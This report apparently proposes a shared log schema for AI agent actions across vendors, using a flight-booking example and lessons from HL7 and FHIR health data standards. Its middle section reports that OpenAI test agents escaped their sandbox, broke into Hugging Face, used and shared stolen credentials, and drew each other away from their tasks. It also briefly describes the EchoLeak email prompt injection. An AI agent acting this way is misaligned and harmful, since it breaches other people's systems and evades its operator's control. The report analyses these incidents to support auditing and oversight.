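# Designing a shared log format for AI agent actions across vendors

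## Agent action logs and the people who need to read them

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, with limited human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and book travel. An agent action log records what an agent did during a task, such as the pages it opened, the messages it sent and the payments it made. Since nobody watches most of the steps, the log is the main account of what happened between the instruction and the result.

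Many companies supply agents, and their logs differ. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that different frameworks (the software kits developers use to build agents) structure messages and describe actions differently. It also found that analysis tools usually need a new adapter for each new format as a result. A company can manage this when debugging its own agent, but it becomes a problem when a task passes through several companies and someone outside all of them has to work out what went wrong.

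### One booking, three records

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives an example of such a task, which is slightly adapted here. A user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a non-refundable business-class ticket. To get her money back, she has to know whether her own agent, the agency's or the airline's was at fault.

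All three agents work in roughly the same way. A language model produces text, some of which is a tool call, a request in a fixed form that contains the name of a tool and the details the tool needs. The software around the model decides whether to run the call. If it runs the call, it returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. An action record is a structured log entry about one thing that an agent did, tried to do or lacked permission to do. Delegation is when one agent gives another a task and the authority to carry it out, as happens twice in the flight example.

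A trace ties the records of one task together. Many companies monitor their systems with software from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its *Traces* page defines a trace as the path of a request through an application. Every step on the path carries identifiers for the whole trace, for itself and for its parent, the step that led to it. A program can use these three identifiers to rebuild the sequence. A schema defines which fields a record has, what the fields mean and which values they may take.

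In this report, a vendor supplies an agent, its model, or the software that runs it. An operator runs the agent for its own purposes or its customers'. The agency and the airline are both operators. An auditor is anyone outside the team that ran the agent who needs to determine what it did.

Suppose an auditor has one record of the booking from each of the three agents, and each agent comes from a different fictional vendor.

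| | User's agent, vendor A | Agency's agent, vendor B | Airline's agent, vendor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | `ts: 2026-11-03T09:14:07Z` | `eventTime: 03/11/2026 10:14` | `epoch: 1793697251` |
| Action | `tool: book_trip` | `action: fare.request` | `op: TKT_ISSUE` |
| Details | `args: LHR-JFK, lowest fare` | `cabin: any` | `class: J` |
| Reference | `run: r-7781` | `cust_ref: K-20455` | `order: ZQ4M8T` |
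| Outcome | `status: ok` | `result: 2` | `rc: 0` |

The three vendors record time differently. Vendor C counts seconds from the start of 1970, and its number converts to 09:14:11 on 3 November in universal time, four seconds after vendor A's entry. Vendor B's entry has no time zone or seconds, and an American reader would take its date for 11 March. If the agency's server is set to Paris time, the request was made in the same minute as the other two entries. If the server is set to universal time, the request came an hour after the airline issued the ticket and probably belongs to another booking. The references don't show which is correct, because no two of them match.

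The outcome codes are worse. `ok` may mean that the user got what she asked for, or only that the tool call returned without an error. `0` is a common code for success. `2` could mean almost anything, including "completed with a substitution", which a reader of the log would need to know.

The user's fare limit also disappeared between the first record, which contains "lowest fare", and the second, which contains "any" cabin. Either her agent left it out of the message to the agency, or the agency's agent received it and dropped it. Neither record contains the message. None of the three records shows whether anyone told the user that the ticket was non-refundable, or whether she agreed.

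*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who checks a rule against a log can reach three results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. For example, if no record has a field for approval, an auditor can't tell whether an agent followed the rule "no non-refundable ticket without the user's approval", however many events the vendors log. The paper proves this formally and admits that it is not a deep result, but it means that whoever chooses the fields also chooses which rules anyone can check later.

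The invented records are not unusually bad. Wang and colleagues found that existing approaches record an agent's own steps well, but are much less consistent in recording the permissions behind an action and the links between agents. Their survey covers research systems and leaves out industrial documentation, so it is weaker evidence about commercial products. They also warn that a common structure does not guarantee a common meaning. An auditor could rename `status`, `result` and `rc` to `outcome` and still not know what the values `ok`, `2` and `0` mean.

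### Debugging logs and evidence

Vendors mostly built these logs for their own engineers and their customers' engineers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for logs that reveal tampering, notes that the mainstream tracing products, including LangSmith and Langfuse, capture prompts and tool calls for debugging and monitoring. Their design depends on a cooperative operator, which is reasonable when the reader works for the operator. An engineer who sees `result: 2` can look it up in the source code or ask a colleague, and she has no reason to suspect that someone has altered the entry.

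An auditor has no access to the code or to a colleague who can explain it, and may well be suspicious. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore treats logging and audit as separate functions. Developers add debugging entries wherever they think them useful, without guaranteeing that the set is complete. Audit evidence has to let someone unfamiliar with the system reconstruct, perhaps long afterwards, what it did and under whose authority. Tallam asks that evidence records follow the same schema, form a complete set, make any alteration detectable, and still be of some use when the auditor can get only part of them.

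In the flight example, completeness is the hardest property to achieve. In Tallam's design, a single component decides on each action and writes one record of the decision. This is feasible inside one company, but no single component does this across a user's assistant, a travel agency and an airline, so each records only its own side.

Each also has an interest in the result. The airline would like to keep the sale, and it holds the record of that sale. Kühlewind and Birkholz make the general point that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry (operating data), but cannot by itself give a third party a record that its producer is unable to disown. Protection against undetected editing is still rare, and only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any.

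The same event can appear in both kinds of record. The debugging log will often be more detailed, with complete prompts and timings to the millisecond, but those details can't replace the approval or message missing from it.

### Who wants to read them

An investigator trying to find the cause of an incident wants nearly all the information available. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides this information into activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. For the flight, it would include the web page text that the model processed, the exact model version, and the contents of the shopping basket before and after the agent changed it. The investigator needs this range of information because the possible causes are so different, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool, or an instruction to the agent that somebody hid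 in a web page.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what happens without such material. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe it, but they omit the details needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incident reporting, adds to this material the identity under which each tool call ran. Without it, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator mismanaged its credentials or the agent bypassed the access controls.

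A regulator wants to know only whether someone broke a rule and who is responsible. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that under UK guidance on consumer law, the business that deploys an agent is responsible for a breach, not the company that designed or trained the model. A regulator looking into the flight would therefore need the name of the business that deployed each agent, but none of the three records above includes it.

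The customer wants her money back, but a software agent can probably bind her to a purchase that no human reviewed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* bases this on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted. Under the Act, she may be able to escape the contract if she had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, so her case could depend on whether a confirmation screen appeared and what it showed. CBA, a trade group for US banks, warns that the legal limits on a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments may not cover her either, since she gave the agent her payment details herself. Banks have an interest in that reading because they may otherwise bear the loss, but it still gives the customer a strong reason to want a record of exactly what she authorised. The company may want the same record because, as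 the Future of Privacy Forum notes, logs can help a business show that the user did authorise the agent.

Some people affected by an agent's actions never used an agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) mentions a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger needs to see the one action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to have the mistake corrected. She doesn't need the full trace, and shouldn't get it, since it may contain a lot of other people's data. The paper proposes different views for different readers, all linked to the same action identifier and source record.

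People affected by an agent's actions currently have little information they can use. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 of them, but a way to challenge an action in only one. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail and could not see companies' internal procedures, so the count measures what an outsider can find out, which is what matters for the stranded passenger.

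### Ninety-six translators or twenty

Suppose 12 vendors each have their own log format, and 8 reviewing bodies, such as regulators and accident investigators, each have their own software for reading logs. Without a shared format, each body needs a translator for every vendor, for a total of 96 translators (12 × 8). With a shared format, each vendor writes one translator from its own format into the shared one, and each body writes one from the shared format into its own software, for a total of 20 (12 + 8). A thirteenth vendor adds eight translators without the shared format and one with it.

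The reduction in translators depends on having many parties on both sides. The flight dispute has three vendors, and if there is one investigator, it requires three translators without a shared format and four with it. By this measure, the shared format helps bodies that see many cases from many vendors, but doesn't help with a single dispute.

A shared schema determines what agents record while the information still exists. This is a better argument for it than the difficulty of translating between formats, since AI models can now write translators or do the translating themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a prototype, FOAP, that uses a language model to convert records of any structure to a common form while keeping the originals. In its evaluation, conversion succeeded less often as events became more varied and took longer as they became more complex. Better models will probably reduce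 both problems, but no translator can supply the time zone that the agency's agent never recorded or the message that nobody kept.

Clinical data standards, above all those published by Health Level Seven (HL7), are the precedent for this work. Health care has faced the same problem for decades, because hospitals and clinics buy software from many vendors and their sensitive records must move with patients from one organisation to another.

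### Recording, keeping and handing over

A schema defines the form of a record, but it cannot by itself make anyone create the record, keep it or hand it over. Those duties have to come from law, contracts or commercial pressure.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 21 requires them to give an authority access on a reasoned request, to the extent that the logs are under their control. The recording and access duties apply from 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for others. An agent that books holiday flights would probably not count as high-risk.

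Article 12 lists the purposes that the logs must serve but doesn't prescribe a common format, so a vendor could meet all three duties with logs that no outsider can read. Even a vendor that adopted a shared schema in full could delete its logs after a month. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A user who disputes her ticket after six weeks may find that the logs no longer exist.

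A party can also decline to keep a log. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that the architecture in their draft does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to log what happened at its boundary. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggested that the business deploying an agent and the provider of the tool it uses could both keep logs, which would partly help by creating two records of each exchange. If the airline kept nothing, the auditor would still have the agency's record of what it sent, but the agency is one of the three suspects.

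## Deciding what questions the log must answer

A safe way to design a shared schema is to list the questions an auditor must be able to answer, and then work out which fields are needed to answer them. Merging the fields that vendors already record is riskier, because it would carry over the gaps in debugging logs, such as the missing approval in the flight example. A real incident is a good source of questions, because people needed the answers and had to rely on whatever records existed.

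In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had not intended them to leave the test environment. OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's accounts describe in unusual detail which records existed, who had them and how long it took to put them together.

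### Who held the records

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the order of events and list the credentials involved. But the company did not know which model had driven the agents, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

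Hugging Face published a fuller timeline of the attack on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary. The company recovered about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. They came from logs that the agents had left on a third-party sandbox for running code. Hugging Face obtained these logs while it was stopping the intrusion, then matched them to its own platform logs.

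Even the ownership of the sandbox was complicated, because it was an application that a customer ran on Modal's cloud platform, according to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face amended its timeline to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal itself. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services, and public tools such as code-paste and screenshot websites.

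The last three rows of this table are partly inference.

| Organisation | Records it held | What it could not tell from them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' work, logs from its internal package server, security alerts | Whether Hugging Face was investigating the same activity |
| Hugging Face | Its platform logs, and the agent logs it recovered from the sandbox | Which company ran the agents, and with which model |
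| Modal's customer | The agent logs on the sandbox | Who was sending the commands |
| "Organization 1", a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Files that the agents had put in one user's account | Who had put them there |
| Paste, screenshot and similar websites | Possibly logs of requests | What the requests were for |

The two companies also give different starting dates. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, while Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 actions, 4,914 of them on 9 and 10 July, so more than a quarter came before the compromise as OpenAI dates it. Neither date is wrong, but an auditor can reconcile them only if each record identifies the system it concerns.

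### What joined the two investigations

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the announcement, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, but OpenAI's later written report gives the 17th.

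On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Nothing connected the activity with Hugging Face at the time. Responders then discovered that the agents had been storing files in an account at Organization 1, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it replied that it had already revoked two of them in its own response to the intrusion. It also said it had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account during its investigation.

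Two revoked credentials, a hostname and a shared outside account linked the two investigations. None was designed for joining logs, and each has weaknesses in that role. More than one intruder can steal the same credential, so OpenAI treats the match as showing only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. The hostname identified a server that many agents shared, and several agents used the outside account, which belonged to a third party. These clues could not show which of OpenAI's agents had taken which of the 17,600 actions. A trace identifier could have done so if both sides had recorded it.

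OpenAI also made the connection partly by luck. It says the activity that triggered the alert played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert, and OpenAI might have made the connection much later.

### Turning the case into questions

Account names did not reliably identify who acted. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, so an entry in Hugging Face's logs could list someone who had no part in the intrusion. Inside OpenAI, many test runs shared one credential for the package server, so it couldn't be used to tell agents apart. A common record needs an identifier for each running agent and the name of its operator, both separate from the credential.

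A valid credential doesn't establish authority either. OpenAI gave each agent a task, but the agents also sent one another requests, and OpenAI found that these messages drew some of them away from their goals. The log should therefore record the operator's original task separately from later requests. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that an agent can carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user, so the log needs both the instruction and the identity of whoever gave it. The Hugging Face case doesn't show what to record about approvals, because nobody approved the intrusion. The question about approvals comes from the flight example, which is a good reason to check the list against a more ordinary case.

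The public learned in stages which models were involved. On 21 July OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model", without making clear whether there were others. A week later it described the unnamed model as an internal research prototype, and its August report identified only those two models. The log must record each model's configuration as well as its version name. The name alone would have misled an auditor, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the test with fewer safeguards than the public product of the same name.

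Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so a log limited to completed actions would have left out most of the incident. Failures can also come early enough to serve as a warning. In OpenAI's table of events, three requests to outside addresses returned error code 400 on 6 July, soon after the company rebuilt its package server. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet for the first time since the rebuild. Web servers commonly return code 400 for requests they cannot process, so an auditor who saw only the code could not tell whether a rule had blocked the agent or the agent had made a mistake.

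A record of success can be just as ambiguous. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service was in a test mode, which simulates the action without performing it. An auditor who saw only the command "delete" and the outcome "ok" would conclude that the data was gone.

On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and made them available to agents in other test runs. If each record pointed only to the previous step in the same run, an auditor could not trace the credentials back to the agent that found them. Each record must therefore also identify the source of whatever the agent used, in this case the message containing the credentials. *Visibility into AI Agents* noted in 2024 that investigators may have to combine the logs of different agents if one in effect continues another's work.

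In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to answer similar questions about models, instructions and the order of events, using transcripts that had no times for individual actions.

The table below lists the questions and the fields needed to answer them. The amount each reader needs is a judgement based on this case and the flight.

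| Question | Fields needed | Investigator | Regulator | Customer | Affected third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agent identifier; operator's name | All | Operator's name | Operator's name | Operator's name |
| Under whose authority? | Task and who set it; later requests; approvals; credential and its owner | All | All | What the customer approved | Authority the agent claimed |
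| With which model version? | Model, version and configuration | All | All | None | None |
| On whose system? | Platform; account holder; data affected | All | All | Customer's own data | Own systems and data |
| What was refused? | Outcome and reason; whether the action was real or simulated | All | Refusals under a rule | Refusals of the customer's request | Attempts on own systems |
| What followed from what? | Universal time; preceding action; source of each input | All | When the cause is in dispute | None | None |

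One organisation can have more than one of these roles. Hugging Face was an affected third party that also had to act as an investigator. OpenAI was the operator, but on 17 July it was asking a customer's question, whose answer would be in the fourth row.

The regulator's column is a minimum, judging by what US officials later requested. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve all its records of the incident. US Rep. Casar's office asked for the logs themselves and called OpenAI's 31 August reply insufficient because it did not include them. Delaware's Department of Justice had served a subpoena by 2 November, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Officials who don't trust a company's summary will want to read the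 records as an investigator would.

An action log can't answer some of the officials' questions. In House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez request briefing from OpenAI following serious AI security incident*, two members of Congress ask why OpenAI did not identify the activity sooner. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about earlier containment failures and restrictions on independent investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. The answers depend on what employees knew and decided, which an agent's action records don't include. An optional field for the operator's incident file number would at least help an auditor find that file.

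### How many days a schema could have saved

OpenAI's table of events dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face machine to 11 July. The companies made the connection on 20 July, nine days after that disclosure and eleven days after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. The estimate that follows is an inference from these dates, not a finding by either company.

A common schema would probably not have saved any time in the first five days, from 11 to 16 July. Agents that act outside the tools their operator gave them do not send the target a record of their actions, so Hugging Face had only the ordinary logs of its own machines. Several of its security tools produced signals during the intrusion, as noze notes, but the company did not give the alerts enough priority or connect them in time. A schema for agent actions would not have changed how those tools worked.

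After the intrusion ended on 13 July, Hugging Face had a large amount of evidence to analyze. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical. Hugging Face used AI models, which did in hours what would usually take days, so tidier logs would have helped it little. It didn't know who operated the agents, and no schema could have made them leave the operator's name on somebody else's sandbox. The hostname might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, but looking up a hostname's owner doesn't require a shared log format.

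A log could more plausibly have shortened the four days from 16 to 20 July, because OpenAI controlled the software that ran the agents. That software could have recorded each tool call and its target system. Hugging Face could then have asked OpenAI to search those records for anything its agents did on Hugging Face's systems between 9 and 13 July. A search on 17 July, when the two companies were already in contact, would have saved three days, and one prompted by the announcement itself would have saved four.

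A common log format would have helped Hugging Face, though OpenAI could have searched its own logs in any format. Hugging Face did not know which company to ask, so it would have had to send the same query to every company that might have been running the agents. That is practical only if the fields in the query mean the same thing in each company's logs.

Even three days may be optimistic. On 17 July OpenAI was checking whether it was a victim, and may have seen no reason to search its own agents' records. A search for Hugging Face might also have missed many of those records, because the agents reached it through other services and the records could have listed the package server or the sandbox as the target. To avoid this, the schema would need separate fields for the system an agent contacted directly and, where the software can determine it, the final destination.

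OpenAI also lost time before the nine days began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the compromise. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. A shared format would not have saved this time, because OpenAI's own staff had already seen the evidence.

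## How clinical data standards succeeded and failed

In the 1980s, a hospital's billing system often couldn't read data from its laboratory system. A committee of healthcare providers, vendors and consultants formed in March 1987 to work on a common format, according to HL7's *Introduction* to a later version of its standard. That committee became HL7, which has since designed three main formats for exchanging clinical data.

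### Version 2 and its optional fields

A version 2 message is plain text. Each line, or segment, begins with a three-letter code, and vertical bars separate its fields. A hospital might send the message below to an imaging centre when it admits a patient. It is shortened and adapted from an example in *History of FHIR*, a lesson from the US National Institutes of Health, with invented measurements and an invented last line.

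```
MSH|^~\&|MegaReg|HospC|SuperOE|ImgCtr|20060529090131-0500||ADT^A01|01052901|P|2.5
PID|||56782445||SAMPLE^BARRY||19620910|M
OBX|1|NM|^Body Height||1.65|m|||||F
OBX|2|NM|^Body Weight||58|kg|||||F
ZPV|2|N
```

The header (`MSH`) contains the sender, the receiver, the time and the type of message, where `A01` means an admission. The time includes its UTC offset, which the travel agency's record in the flight example lacked. `PID` identifies the patient, and each `OBX` line is one observation. The field for the kind of observation has room for a code and a name, separated by a caret, but here the code is missing. A person can understand "Body Height", but the imaging centre's software has to look for those exact words, and another hospital may send "HEIGHT" or "Ht".

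HL7 reserves segment codes that start with Z for anything a hospital or vendor wants to add. An imaging centre that receives `ZPV|2|N` from a hospital can't tell what it means unless someone at the hospital explains it.

This looseness helped version 2 spread. HL7 designed it for applications with very different internal structures, and began with the connections its members needed most. A vendor could fill in the fields it had, leave most of the others empty and put the rest of its data in a Z segment, without redesigning its product. *Health Data Standards and Terminologies A Tutorial*, from the National Library of Medicine, still describes version 2 as the most used exchange standard in the United States. HL7 itself put usage at 95% of US healthcare organisations in 2024.

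The looseness also meant that two conforming systems usually needed custom work before they could exchange anything. *HL7 FHIR*, by Bender and Sartipi, describes interfaces that the specification defined to about 80%, leaving the rest to each site. For example, if a laboratory's software requires an insurance number that the hospital's software treats as optional, a message without one fails even though both systems follow the standard. The people connecting each pair of systems have to agree on the optional fields and the codes, which is much of the work that a shared format is meant to remove. The paper mentions one attempt to reduce this work, in which 15 representatives of software vendors, laboratories, physicians' organisations, government agencies and HL7 wrote tighter rules for sending laboratory results to doctors' offices.

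Version 2 has another weakness, described by Jaffe, Hammond and two other HL7 insiders in *Healthcare IT Standards and the Standards Development Process* (2009). It identifies a step in a workflow only by a rather vague "trigger event", such as a doctor's order for a test. Inside one hospital, everyone knows what should happen between the order and the signed result. Outside it, the parties often don't know one another's roles, and the message doesn't explain them, as with the three companies in the flight example.

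### Version 3 and its single model

HL7's next format, version 3, was much more systematic. In the early 1990s, HL7 volunteers started work on the Reference Information Model, a single model of all healthcare information in which every item in a version 3 message would have a defined place. Jaffe and colleagues explain that the goal was for two people who started from the same requirements to be able to generate identical specifications with software. HL7 first published version 3 in 2004.

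HL7's model describes everything as entities in roles that participate in acts. In a height measurement, for example, a person in the role of patient and another in the role of nurse participate in an act of observation. To produce a message, a designer removes or restricts the parts of the general model that the message doesn't need. Programmers normally do the opposite and build software by adding parts together, and HL7 supplied no tool to turn its models into working software. Bender led the development of one, which took about 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work.

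A precise data model did not guarantee that data meant the same thing in every system. Ontario and Alberta built their patient registries from the same version 3 specification, but Bender and Sartipi report that the registries were incompatible and behaved differently when merging two records for the same person. Bender and Sartipi both worked on version 3 and its successor, so they have first-hand knowledge but are not neutral.

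In August 2011 Grahame Grieve, who had spent years trying to make HL7 version 3 easier to use, published *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* on the Health Intersections blog. He accepted that version 3 could work for anyone with enough skill and money, but argued that it could not serve as a general standard, for several reasons. It imposed consistency on a field whose inconsistencies were mostly not HL7's to remove. Later changes were so expensive that the designers had to model everything in advance, and the result was too big to implement without a large programme and expert insiders. HL7 had also tried to satisfy too many kinds of implementer and had satisfied none.

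Grieve then argued the opposite in *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011). He pointed out that several national health programmes had needed more than version 2 could offer and had made version 3 work. In his view, HL7 had also gathered an enormous set of clinical requirements and shown that software could exchange richly modelled data.

Grieve summarised the replies in *v3 has failed?* (2011). They mostly defended those achievements or argued that the task was impossibly hard anyway. He said he used to believe the task was impossibly hard too, but after writing a simpler specification himself and rereading version 3, he decided that version 3 made a hard task harder. Other readers wanted HL7 to invest in better software tools, which he thought would only spend more money on a design with the wrong foundations. He narrowly sided with the view that version 3 had failed, meaning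 that HL7 could not build its future on it, and reported that nobody really disagreed with that claim.

Grieve was promoting his own replacement for version 3 at the time, so he was not impartial, but later events support him. A copy of HL7's product list shows the version 3 suite as retired and version 2.9.1 as active.

One part of version 3, the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), did well. CDA is a format for documents such as discharge summaries, and NIH describes its US variant as the most widely adopted use of version 3. Jaffe and colleagues note that a message has no further use once the receiving system has processed it, whereas a clinical document is signed, must not change and may remain in use indefinitely. CDA also puts readable text next to the coded data, so a doctor can still read the document if the receiving software can't interpret the codes.

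Grieve thought CDA had succeeded almost in spite of its version 3 parts. Many people had told him they would rather put version 2 segments inside something like a web page. The web-like syntax came from outside HL7. In *HL7 at 30* (2016), Alschuler recalls presenting it at a meeting in January 1997 to sceptical members who believed they could do better with their own methods.

### FHIR's small core

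The replacement Grieve drafted became FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, pronounced "fire"). He started from the web interface of a commercial product, Highrise, and wrote the whole draft by hand. His aim, set out in *Letter to RFH Readers* (2011), was that a programmer or a chief information officer should be able to look at the specification for a few minutes and want to build something. FHIR was still based on the Reference Information Model, but implementers no longer had to learn the model.

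FHIR divides clinical information into resources, which are small records that software can request over the web. Each resource covers one kind of thing, such as a patient or a device. FHIR had 32 resources by February 2013, while the 2010 edition of HL7 Version 3 had 194 comparable building blocks.

HL7 kept the resources small with a rule of thumb. According to Health Intersections' *#FHIR and confusion about the 80/20 rule* (2014), a field belongs in a resource only if 80% of systems implement it. The intention was to support everything people use and put the unusual parts somewhere else, but people often take the rule to mean that FHIR covers only 80% of the data. Gerard Freriks, who chaired a European standards group on health records, comes close to this reading in *Is openEHR vs FHIR a modern version of HL7x vs 13606?* The rule is based on existing systems so that committees don't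 fill the standard with wishful designs. It also gives committees grounds to refuse requests for unusual fields, which often come from large vendors or national projects.

The 80/20 rule raises the obvious objection "80% of what?", and Health Intersections' *FHIR Extensions, the 80/20 rule, DICOM and the LONG tail* (2013) acknowledges that this has no simple answer. For example, a field for tooth numbers would easily reach 80% if the committee counted dental systems, but not if it counted hospitals.

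Fields that don't meet the rule become extensions. The resource below adds a fictional patient's citizenship, using an extension that HL7 gives as an example in *Extensibility*. The dots replace the first part of an address.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Patient",
  "extension": [{
    "url": ".../StructureDefinition/patient-citizenship",
    "extension": [{
      "url": "code",
      "valueCodeableConcept": {
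        "coding": [{ "code": "DE", "system": "urn:iso:std:iso:3166" }]
      }
    }]
  }],
  "name": [{ "text": "Anna Weber" }]
}
```

Unlike a Z segment, the extension contains the address of a published definition, so a recipient who has never seen the extension can look it up. In the draft of its next release, HL7 also forbids changing an extension's meaning after publication.

The record has no birth date and doesn't separate Anna's family name from her first name. It still conforms to FHIR because the base specification requires very little. MITRE's *FHIR from 1,000 Feet* explains that requiring a birth date would exclude systems that store a patient's age instead for privacy reasons. Anyone who needs tighter rules for a particular use can publish them as a profile. The example profile omits its title and other administrative fields, and its rule on family names comes from NIH's *Key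 FHIR Resources*.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "StructureDefinition",
  "type": "Patient",
  "derivation": "constraint",
  "differential": { "element": [
    { "path": "Patient.birthDate", "min": 1 },
    { "path": "Patient.name.family", "min": 1 }
  ]}
}
```

Each `min` of 1 makes its field required, so Anna's record fails both rules. A record with a birth date but no name would pass, because the second rule applies only to names that are present. To reject such a record, the profile would also have to require a name.

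Some extensions reverse the meaning of a record. HL7 gives the example of a hospital system that records "anti-prescriptions", instructions not to take a drug for some period. Software that ignored the extension would treat the record as an ordinary prescription. HL7 therefore defines a separate type, the modifier extension, for information that a program can't safely ignore. A program that processes the data without recognising the modifier has to take a precaution, such as rejecting the record, asking a person to check it or attaching a warning to the result.

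HL7 also grades each resource by maturity, from level 0 for a draft to level 5. Level 2 requires a successful test at an event where vendors connect their systems. Level 5 requires five separate systems in real use, in at least two countries. Above level 5, a resource becomes "normative", which means later changes must not break software that already uses it. The grades let HL7 publish experimental and settled material together while showing implementers how far to trust each resource.

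### FHIR in 2026

The current FHIR release is R5, from March 2023, but regulation in the US and Europe still relies on R4, from 2019. MITRE's *FHIR Versions* (2026) reports that US Core, the set of profiles behind many US rules, will skip R5 and move to R6 in 2028 at the earliest, and that R4 is expected to remain the main US version through 2030. The European Health Data Space, the EU's framework for sharing health data, names only R4 so far, according to gematik's *FHIR R6 Workshop im Juni* (2026), the notes of a German workshop.

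R6 went through its second full ballot this summer. The German notes mention another ballot in 2027 and a release no earlier than the end of that year or early 2028. In *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)*, HL7 says that all implementable content in R6 will be normative, so later releases must not break it. R6 itself may break software written for R5. HL7 is still deciding what belongs in the core, and its *ballot intro* includes plans to move some content out because implementers have too little experience with it.

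Profiles have diverged by region and by release. In January, HL7 Europe (2026) put its base and core guide to a vote in two parallel editions, one for R4 and one for R5. At the German workshop, one participant said that the national core profiles couldn't wait for R6, although R4 alone couldn't represent medication adequately. A vendor's claim to support FHIR therefore doesn't identify which release or whose profiles it supports, and a product built for US Core may need more work before a European hospital can use it.

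The evidence on FHIR adoption is mixed. A 2026 survey by HL7 and the software company Firely reached 101 experts in 63 countries. Health Data Management's *Moving down the road to practical uses for interoperability* reports that 62% of them knew of active FHIR use in their countries, but only 20% called FHIR the primary standard. The organisers describe this as continued growth, but their 2025 survey had put active use at over 70% of countries, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights FHIR Momentum, Ongoing Implementation Challenges* (2025). The two surveys had different respondents and may have used different questions, so they can't establish a trend. Wide use also doesn't prove that the design is good, since US certification rules helped push vendors towards FHIR.

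### Same field, different codes

A shared field is of little use if each system fills it with its own codes. Healthcare has large international vocabularies of shared codes, including LOINC, mainly for laboratory tests and measurements, and SNOMED CT, for diagnoses, findings and procedures. FHIR stores each code with the name of its vocabulary. The code `DE` could mean Germany or Delaware, but in Anna Weber's record it means Germany because the `system` value points to the ISO list of countries.

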